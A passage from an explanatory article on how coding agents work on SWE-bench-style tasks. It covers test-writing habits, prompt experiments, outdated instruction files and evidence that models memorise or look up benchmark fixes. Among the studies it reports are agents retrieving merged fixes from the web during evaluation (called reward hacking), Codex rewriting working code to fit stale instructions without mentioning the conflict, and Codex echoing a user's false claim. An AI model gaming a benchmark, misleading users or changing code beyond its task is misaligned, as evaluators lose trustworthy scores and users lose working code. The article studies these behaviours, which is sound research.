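The models that did write tests differed in when they wrote them. On solved tasks, Gemini 3 Pro typically wrote its first test file 54% of the way through the run and its last at 67%. MiniMax M2 began at 35% and was still writing tests at 86%. Across all the models, agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved. A hard bug gives an agent more reason to keep testing, so this difference doesn't show that testing causes failure.

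Most of these files contained few tests in the usual sense. An *assertion* states what should be true and raises an error if it isn't, whereas a print statement only displays a value. The five models that regularly wrote tests produced files with 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. In the pocketclock example, the line `print(format_duration(3600))` displays "60 minutes", and the agent has to notice that this is wrong. The line `assert format_duration(3600) == "1 hour"` would fail even if nobody read the output.

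Agents therefore seem to use test files largely to find out what the code does. When an agent is unsure of the right answer, printing has an advantage over asserting because a print statement can't reject a correct patch, although it can't reject a wrong one either.

### Reading first or checking afterwards

The blog analysis by nilenso shows at what point in a run two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did each kind of work. It covers 730 runs by each model on SWE-bench Pro, in SWE-agent with the standard plan in the prompt. A program sorted every step into a category and scaled every run to the same length so that long and short runs could be averaged.

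Sonnet 4.5 made its first edit 35% of the way through an average run and had finished the main changes by 62%. It spent much of the remaining time on checks. GPT-5 read for longer and made its first edit at 50%. Sonnet 4.5 took about three verification steps for every edit, and GPT-5 took one for every three edits. About 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no verification, even though the plan given to the agent included rerunning its reproduction script after the edit.

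That last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the program classified scripts partly by name:

| Action, total over 730 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Created a script with a name like `test_...` | 2,633 | 18 |
| Created a script with a name like `repro...` or `demo...` | 157 | 463 |
| Ran a script with a name like `repro...` or `demo...` | 375 | 1,067 |
| Ran a broad test suite | 5,942 | 585 |

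Running `repro.py` after an edit counts as reproduction in this analysis, but Liu and colleagues would count it as validation. Some of GPT-5's "unverified" runs may therefore have checked the patch with a reproduction script. However, classifying scripts by name can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 ran broad test suites ten times as often as GPT-5.

The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues counted only files with "test" in a particular part of the name, so they would have missed most of GPT-5.2's scripts if it names them as GPT-5 did. They also did not count runs of the project's existing tests or short programs typed into the command line. The 2.4% figure is good evidence that GPT-5.2 has an unusual habit, but not that it rarely checks its work.

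nilenso made a looser comparison of later models using the sessions of one programmer, Mario Zechner, who worked through bug reports with an agent and guided it as it went. His opening prompt told the agent to analyse the problem and wait for permission before changing anything. The first edit came at 47% of the session with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at 63% with GPT-5.4. Both figures are 12 or 13 points later than in the benchmark runs, and the gap between the two families is about the same. The prompt may have delayed both without removing the difference between them, but the models, scaffold and tasks had also changed.

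### Late-2026 models

The largest comparison so far includes much newer models. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent GitHub tasks. They measured each agent's workflow in six ways, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs.

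They then found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of these pairs, the agents differed significantly on at least three of the six measures. To see how often this would happen by chance, the researchers split each agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared them. The halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time. So agents with similar scores often use different methods, although two agents with the same score may have solved different tasks.

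Some models take far more actions than others. On a common set of 110 tasks, Claude Opus 5 took 47.6 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and Sol 11.6, but their numbers of test runs were much closer, at 6.6 and 4.6. Sol did more with each command, reading 800 lines of a file at once where Opus 5 made a series of narrow searches. The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has examined. Sol also tested its patches in all three of the paper's case studies, so GPT-5's apparent tendency not to do so may not apply to its successors.

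Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether an agent's habits are distinctive enough to identify it. They summarised each of 111 agents with eight numbers, leaving out its success rate, number of actions and tool names. They calculated these numbers separately on two halves of the repositories, then matched the two sets. The closest match was the right agent 85.1% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Nearly all of the agents shared a scaffold, so scaffold differences don't explain this result, but differences in the tasks each agent attempted could explain part of it.

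In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) identified ten older agents with similar accuracy from their sequences of actions. One was fine-tuned on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The actions of these two models were about twice as close as those of other pairs, as we would expect if fine-tuning copies the frequencies in the examples.

Smaller studies found similar differences. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes three models making the same small repair in one scaffold. DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked at related tests and ran them. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote new programs that came with a demonstration script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini Flash in none.

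A model's habits can also depend on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, at different settings. From the lowest to the highest, exploring and reading actions rose from 14.4 to 27.1 per run, and the share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. The number of times it ran tests barely changed (4.7 and 5.4).

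### Asking for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues went on to change the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. For the latter two they also removed the hint about edge cases. Each model then attempted all 500 tasks again:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
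|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Gemini's figure looks low only because it already wrote tests on most tasks. When prompted to write tests, it did so on 184 of the 190 tasks where it previously had not. GPT-5.2 complied almost as often, although in some cases it could have done so just by giving a script a different name. The instruction not to write test files was less effective. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote them in 151 runs and DeepSeek in 73. Different models received the two instructions, so we can't be sure that stopping a habit is harder than starting one.

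None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. It would be easy to conclude that the test files were useless, but the experiment was too small to show that. With the new prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 43 tasks it had previously failed and failed 56 it had previously solved. The net change and its approximate standard error are

$$\frac{43-56}{500}=-2.6\%, \qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{43+56}}{500}\approx 2.0\%$$

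The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a loss of 32 tasks, more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the first table.

To show that the two prompts are equivalent, the researchers would have to choose the largest difference they would ignore (two points, say) and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. Chen and colleagues accept that their results do not establish equal effectiveness. They also warn that some of the original runs used different scaffold versions or model providers, so the prompt may not have caused every change.

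GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others. The tests may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others. But an agent also solves a different set of tasks each time it runs with the same prompt, so these changes may just be random variation.

The savings are much clearer. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens and 35% fewer model calls. A developer might well accept a loss of accuracy for that, if the loss is small.

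### Useful or merely habitual?

A habit is useful if the agent does worse without it. By that definition, the experiment leaves the value of new test files uncertain. It doesn't measure the value of testing in general, because agents told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests. In the plan study, GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan left out validation altogether.

Comparisons between agents suggest that testing helps but isn't always necessary. Across the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50). The exception was the Doubao model in the Trae scaffold, which solved 78% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. It may have written correct patches without needing to test them.

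Some checks are almost certainly wasted. nilenso found that Sonnet 4.5 often reran tests that had already passed, without having changed the program. Training that rewards only the final result could easily produce this habit.

A new test can also fail to show whether the bug is fixed. Suppose an agent fixes pocketclock and then checks that it displays a duration of two hours as "2 hours". It does, but it also did before the fix. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, identify such checks by running each of the agent's tests on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the developer's fix. A test is good evidence of a repair if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the other two.

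Some agents were then told how their tests had come out on the buggy code, while others got a reminder designed to draw as much attention without this information. The information reduced the share of runs that ended without adequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points, with no detectable drop in repair success. So at least some agents habitually test without always checking whether the test could have failed, but will write a better one if they learn that the first was uninformative.

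### When instructions override the code

Chen and colleagues showed that a prompt can change how an agent works. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, October 2026) found that instructions had an even stronger effect on what agents wrote. It studied the files, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, where developers give coding agents standing instructions. These files often go out of date. For example, a team may switch from print statements to a logging library and forget to delete the line that tells agents to print.

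The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's own preference could not favour the file or the code overall.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 of those 80 runs, it changed working modules to fit the outdated instructions, which broke the original tests in 17 cases.

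Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and neither agent rewrote existing code.

They attribute this to how the agent receives the two sources. The scaffold presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a command. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over command output so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. Outdated instructions get the same priority.

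An earlier experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) supports this. In all 39 trials, agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it, even when the standard called for the worse practice, such as using floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors.

A clear instruction therefore often overrides a default. However, the agent has to choose between `print` and `logging` anyway, and either takes about the same effort. A workflow instruction requires the agent to add or leave out whole steps, and may be harder to enforce, as Kimi's 151 runs with forbidden test files suggest.

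How an agent handles a conflict between the user and the project's documentation may also be a habit. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insisted on a claim that the documentation contradicted. Over six such replies, Codex always went along with the claim without pointing out the contradiction, and Claude Code never did.

A longer prompt doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour more. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, with about 350 characters of instructions, and in OpenHands, with 5,602. The model averaged 18.2 validation actions per run in SWE-agent and 20.0 in OpenHands, so the extra detail made little difference. Because both prompts told the model to explore, reproduce, edit and test, the comparison doesn't show whether it would have followed those steps unprompted.

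Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Perhaps these models now do by default what earlier ones had to be told to do. But the same score can come from different ways of working, as the matched pairs on SWE-rebench show.

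In everyday projects, agents follow instructions less reliably than in Xu and Wu's experiment. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects' instruction files against the changes agents later made in those projects. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This all-or-nothing split is partly due to thin data, since half of the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, but it persisted among instructions with at least five.

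Average compliance was 49% for instructions about testing and 64% for those about the details of the code. These figures are rough because programs checked compliance, and only 71% of a sample of those programs tested the instruction correctly. The study also had to leave out many workflow instructions, such as running a code checker before submitting, because the finished change doesn't show whether the agent followed them.

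## Evidence that models remember benchmark tasks

An agent's trajectory shows its habits but may not clearly show whether it remembered a fix, so researchers test for memory separately. They remove the information the model would need to work out the solution and see what it can still produce.

### Taking the repository away

In a *memory probe*, the model gets part of a task, such as the issue or just an ID number, but no repository or tools. Whatever it gets right must come from the prompt, general knowledge of programming, or training data about the project. The probe is informative only if the first two can't explain the answer.

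Suppose we show a model only the bug report that pocketclock displays "60 minutes" after exactly one hour. If the model names the file `text/units.py`, that is weak evidence of contamination, because familiarity with the repository would be enough. If it says the fix is to make a comparison include equality, that is more specific, but a good programmer could infer it from the word "exactly". Even reproducing the new line `if seconds >= HOUR:` word for word would not prove much, because the line is short and fairly obvious. But if the developer had also added an odd comment or a function with an unusual name, the model could hardly reproduce those without having seen them.

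We can put this more precisely. A piece of evidence $E$ changes the odds that the model trained on the fix by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid E)}{P(\text{unseen}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{seen})}{P(E\mid \text{unseen})}\times\frac{P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{unseen})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the right file 90% of the time if it has seen the fix and 45% of the time if it hasn't. Naming the right file then doubles the odds that the model has seen the fix. If it quotes an unusual comment 5% of the time after seeing the fix, but only once in 100,000 attempts otherwise, a correct quotation multiplies those odds by 5,000. Failing to quote the comment hardly changes them, since models can't repeat most of their training data on request.

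Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) graded answers on a scale like this one in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. For every model they tested, they found some sign of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

### OpenAI's audit

The best-known probes appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task never explicitly mentions. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and included the point that the code it was working on might be older than that.

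GPT-5.2 may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the patch. But the release notes describe part of the solution, and the model recalled this information while attempting the task, whereas most other evidence shows only what a model can recall when asked.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its instructions, its question, or the opening words of the other model's answer, and could adapt its approach to earlier replies. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published:

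| Model | Task | What the prompt contained | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | django-11451: a login attempt without a username should not query the database | The ID and part of the title | The file, the function and the new two-line check |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | astropy-13236: stop converting certain arrays automatically | The ID, the topic and a request for the comment above the relevant code | The file, the function, the comment and the four lines below it |
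| Gemini 3 Flash | django-11099: usernames can end with a line break | Only the ID | The gist of the issue, and the new pattern in both places where the fix changes it |

The Gemini example is the most convincing. Nothing in the number 11099 suggests usernames, so the model must have associated that ID with the fix.

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but the model put the new check in the wrong place. Some Django projects identify users by a field other than the username, such as an email address. In those projects, the username is empty until the patched function fills it in. The gold patch checks for an empty username after that step, but GPT-5.2 put the check before it, which would have locked those users out. The model evidently remembered the new lines, but it would still have needed to read the code or run a test to place them correctly.

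The Claude example shows that Claude had certainly memorised part of the astropy repository, but it doesn't necessarily support OpenAI's suggestion that Claude had seen the fix. The gold patch only deletes code, and the comment and four lines that Claude quoted are the ones it deletes. They were in the repository before the fix, where any agent attempting the task would see them. Claude had also been told in the prompt that the change stopped the conversion.

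OpenAI concludes that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions. It does not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark is affected. The persistent questioning helps the probe find memories but makes it a poor test of whether they would surface in normal use. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

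### Tests that only memory can pass

The same audit also found faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the other seven had various problems.

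In pylint-4551, for example, the user asks for a diagram tool to use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent could add the feature correctly and still fail every test in that file because it gave the function another name. In sympy-18199, the developer's change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

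A flawed test does not show that any model has seen the answer. It does make having seen it much more valuable, because an agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass where a better programmer without that memory would fail. Let $b$ be the share of tasks with such faults, $s$ the agent's success rate on the sound tasks and $m$ its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

$$(1-b)\,s + b\,m$$

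With 82 faulty tasks out of 500, $b$ is 0.164, so an agent that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score 83.6%. Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview in the system card released with the model in April 2026. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed about 63% of the faulty ones to reach that score.

Memory is one way to do that, but a strong model might also guess a function's name from the project's conventions or add related features without being asked. Some of the 82 tasks may also be more solvable than the reviewers thought. Still, as scores near the maximum, the tasks where memory helps most account for more of the difference between models.

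SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement in February, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24% and notes that some tests pass only if the code uses the exact class names the maintainers chose.

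### Naming the file from the issue alone

A single probe can't tell us how well a model without any memory of the task would have done. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, dealt with this by giving the same probe to ten models on several sets of tasks. The model saw the project's name and the issue, and had to name one file that needed changing. Its answer counted as correct if the developer had changed that file. The averages below come from the scores in the paper's chart:

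| Source of the issues | Number of tasks | Correct file, range over ten models (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76 | 67.0 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71 | 63.5 |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59 | 50.0 |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56 | 50.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. The abstract gives 53% as the highest score on projects outside the benchmark, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Because some issues mention the file, the researchers repeated the analysis without issues that contained a path or an import statement. o3 still got 70% right on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects.

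Liang and colleagues attribute these results to both memory of particular tasks and a bias towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The bias is hard to reconcile with their own figures. If the models knew those projects unusually well, they should also have had an advantage on newer issues from them, but they did no better on these than on issues from other popular projects such as NumPy and pandas, so the advantage seems limited to the older issues.

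Remembered tasks would explain that advantage, but the older issues may also be easier to match to the right files. A mature project has usually fixed its simpler bugs, and its newer issues may involve files that changed or appeared after the model's training. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench has another likely cause, which is that OpenAI's reviewers removed the tasks with unclear descriptions. The newer issues are also an imperfect comparison group. Most of them date from after SWE-bench was created in 2023, but several of the models trained on data from well after that and may have seen some of them.

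Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked for every file that the fix had changed. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with recent tasks from SWE-rebench. They ran the test with the issue alone, then again with a list of all the files in the repository. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percentages (those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar):

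| Tasks | All files, issue only | At least one file, issue only | All files, with list | At least one file, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 68.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 87.2 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 74.0 |

The paper's headline figures come from the first column. The researchers say the models did almost six times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, and about three times as well as on SWE-rebench. In the table, the BeetleBox ratio is closer to five. It falls to 1.7 if we count tasks where the model named at least one correct file.

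The number of files in each fix probably accounts for much of this difference. When a fix changes only one file, naming all the files and naming at least one are the same thing. The model named some but not all of the files in 30.8% of BeetleBox tasks and 7.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so at least those shares of fixes involve several files. A large gap can appear without any difference in memory, because a model with an independent 50% chance of naming each file would name every file in half of the one-file tasks but in only an eighth of the three-file tasks.

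Giving the model the file list raised its chance of naming at least one correct file by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 52 points on the January tasks. With the list, it did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. So without the list, the model mainly lacked the file names for the newer tasks. It had apparently already learned many of the file names in the SWE-bench projects, but it could have learned them from the repositories as easily as from the benchmark's tasks.

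Liang and colleagues found some evidence that models remember code as well as file names. They deleted the functions that the developer had fixed, showed the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's output that also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on issues from other projects.

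Most of a function usually stays the same when someone fixes a bug in it, so a high overlap could come from memory of the old code. The researchers therefore compared the model's version $\hat f$ with both the fixed and the buggy function:

$$\Delta_5 = \mathrm{overlap}_5(\hat f, f_{\text{fixed}}) - \mathrm{overlap}_5(\hat f, f_{\text{buggy}})$$

On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' versions were closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code by about three to six points. We would expect some difference in that direction from any model that understood the issue. But on the newer issues, with the same kind of prompt, most models' versions were closer to the buggy code. This fits memory of the fixes better than general familiarity with the projects, though the differences are small.

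In a final probe, the models saw only the code that came before each change, without the issue text, and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages are probably short enough to guess, and the researchers did not repeat this probe on other sets of tasks, so we don't know what rate to expect from a model that hadn't memorised the tasks.

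### Leaderboards without the suspect tasks

These probes measure what models can recall, but not how much recall raises their scores. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to estimate the effect by removing suspect tasks from published results. (The lead author is Di Wu, whose group is not the one that studied random rewards in Qwen.)

Their method first tests whether a model trained on the repository. It looks for words that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to predict from the text before them, then asks the model to fill them in. In simplified form, if the model gets $k$ out of $n$ right, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

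$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

where $P_0$ is the success rate for a repository that the model has never seen, around 8% for Python. With 50 words we would expect four correct guesses. Ten would have a probability of about 0.6%, which is good evidence that the repository was in the training data.

The second stage checks, without involving the model, whether the developer's fix was still in the repository when the model's training data ended. It assumes that model developers train on recent copies of projects. If both tests are positive, the method flags the task as contaminated. The researchers tested it on three open models with known training data, and it separated contaminated from clean tasks well (an AUC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

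Every closed model tested positive for every repository in the two benchmarks, so for those models only the second stage determined which tasks to remove. For the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified, only 149 to 174 of the 500 tasks remained. Their resolution rates on those tasks were 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, than on all 500. The largest drop was for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, from 70.4% to 62.1%.

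The drops were larger on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark in several programming languages. The largest relative drop, 55.9%, was for SWE-agent with Llama 4. It solved 20 of the original 128 tasks (15.6%) and four of the 58 that remained (6.9%), a difference of less than nine percentage points.

Part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified occurs because the 174 remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 14.4% of them, compared with 8.4% of the full benchmark. If Claude 4 Sonnet had solved the same share of tasks at each difficulty level as on the full benchmark, it would have scored about 67.3% on the remaining tasks, so difficulty rather than memory explains around three of the eight points it lost. By the same calculation, difficulty explains more than half of the drop for the top submission, which used Doubao-Seed.

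The two groups may still differ in other ways. A fix that disappears within a few years was probably in code that its developers were still reworking, and such code may be harder to understand. Tasks whose fixes have disappeared may also be contaminated. As the NVIDIA recipe and others show, model developers also train on pull requests, which preserve a fix even after someone has rewritten the code. This would make the method underestimate the effect of memory.

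The drops were much smaller for newer models. The resolution rate fell by 42.5% for the best GPT-4 submission and by 5.2% for the best one with Doubao-Seed. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better, but a model that solves most tasks of every kind also has less room to show a difference.

A model that has trained on a fix can still fail the task. The researchers examined 30 flagged tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, and in 16 of them the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place. In one case, the fix was a single line in a Django function that formats time zone names, but the agent edited a related function in another file. All ten submissions also solved 61 of the tasks that the method had not flagged.

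### Remembering a fix and using it

Evidence that a model can recall a fix does not show whether an agent used that memory in a particular run. In the Gemini example, the fix for django-11099 replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. Gemini recalled the change, but a model could also have made it from general knowledge of Python, without any memory of Django.

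We can look for signs that agents used remembered patches by comparing their patches with the gold patches, but similarity is hard to interpret. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a patch by OpenAI's Codex that added the same check as the developer, in the same place and with the same return value, but with different error messages. Codex may have reworded a remembered patch, or there may have been only one sensible place to put the check. A match is very weak evidence of memory when the correct fix is a single line.

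Longer pieces of work give better evidence of memorisation. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build 186 programs from specifications and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each program also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 programs, while eight other models never did. In one case, 98% of the sequences in Fable 5's code matched the original, which is very unlikely for a whole program written independently.

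Other benchmarks show little sign of memorisation. *DDBench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 successful patches with the developers' fixes and found that 44 had no line in common with them. Agents also did no better on older bugs or in more popular projects. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that successful patches for its refactoring tasks differed too much from the gold patches for the agents to have copied them from memory. Neither result rules out a model remembering the general idea of a fix.

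Anthropic used a model to estimate the probability that each patch by Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models was memorised. This judge looked for signs such as distinctive comments and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. At the main setting, Anthropic removed a task if any attempt by any of the models looked suspicious, which excluded 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the improvement between the two models. It is weaker evidence about how much memory contributes to either score, because both models may have remembered fixes that the judge missed.

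In one of the runs Anthropic examined, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the developer's version. Its final patch contained the same helper functions as the developer's.

### Looking the fix up

Agents can also produce a near-copy of the gold patch by finding it during the test rather than remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a code editor and has its own coding model, Composer 2.5.

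A model reviewed 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without being shown which ones had passed. It labelled 57% of them as cases where the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web, and 9% as cases where the agent found the fix in the repository's stored history. It labelled 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

Cursor then ran the benchmarks again in an isolated environment, which had no project history and allowed network access only for installing software packages. These are the scores on SWE-bench Pro:

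| Model | Standard environment (%) | Isolated environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history. Isolation also prevents an agent from reading ordinary documentation online, so the inability to find fixes may not explain all of the loss.

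If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved a retrieved fix, those successes make up about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points in isolation, so even if the whole drop came from those tasks, it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them without retrieving a fix.

Run-time lookup differs from contamination because the fix need not be in the model's weights. An agent can look up a fix that someone wrote yesterday, so using only tasks created after the model's training does not prevent lookup.

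An agent that looks up an existing fix may search, edit and test in the usual order, but this isn't a repair workflow, because it fails on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Training may well have given the model a habit of looking for existing fixes, which can be sensible in everyday work. But a score that depends on this habit is weak evidence of whether the agent can diagnose a new bug.

A normal repair step can prompt an agent to search for an existing solution. In one task, about a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, the agent first tried to reproduce the bug. It used the copy of jq installed on the test machine, which was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

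## Experiments that separate a learned workflow from remembered answers

To test whether an agent needed its memory to succeed, researchers change something that memory depends on, keep the task the same, and compare the agent's score and steps before and after. Memory probes and trajectories don't answer this question, because they show only what a model can recall and how an agent worked.

Suppose we rename most of pocketclock, so that `format_duration` in `text/units.py` becomes `render_span` in `output/scales.py`. The comparison is still wrong and the hidden test fails as before. An agent with a general workflow may have to search longer, but it can still reproduce the bug and correct the comparison. An agent that used to open `text/units.py` from memory can no longer find the bug that way.

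The five explanations for a good score lead to different predictions about changes like this:

| Change | General workflow | Remembered fix | Repository familiarity | Benchmark overfitting | Run-time lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the plan | Same order of steps | Quick edit, few checks | Quick route to the right file | Same shortcut as before | Still looks for the fix |
| Rename files and code | More searching, similar score | Lower score if names trigger the memory | More searching, perhaps a lower score | Little change unless the shortcut depends on names | Fix is harder to find |
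| Use new tasks from other projects | Same steps, similar score if equally hard | Advantage disappears | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains if the tasks are similar | Advantage remains if the fix is public |
| Reword the issue or change the scaffold | Little change | Lower score if the wording triggers the memory | Little change | Lower score | Little change |
| Block lookup | No change | No change | No change | No change | Lower score |
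| Ask without the repository | General guesses | Details of the fix | File names and old code | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Blocking lookup is the only change that affects a single explanation. Removing the plan tests where the order of steps comes from. Devstral-small kept most of its steps without the plan, and the DeepSeek models mostly didn't, but an agent can follow its usual order and still finish with a memorised line. A lower score after renaming could mean the agent lost a memory cue, or only that the new names are less helpful. New tasks rule out a remembered fix but may also be harder. Combining two changes in one experiment therefore helps.

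### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues built a tool called SchrodingerRepo, which shows the agent a disguised version of each repository. (The lead author is Silin Chen, not the Zhi Chen who led the study of agents' tests.)

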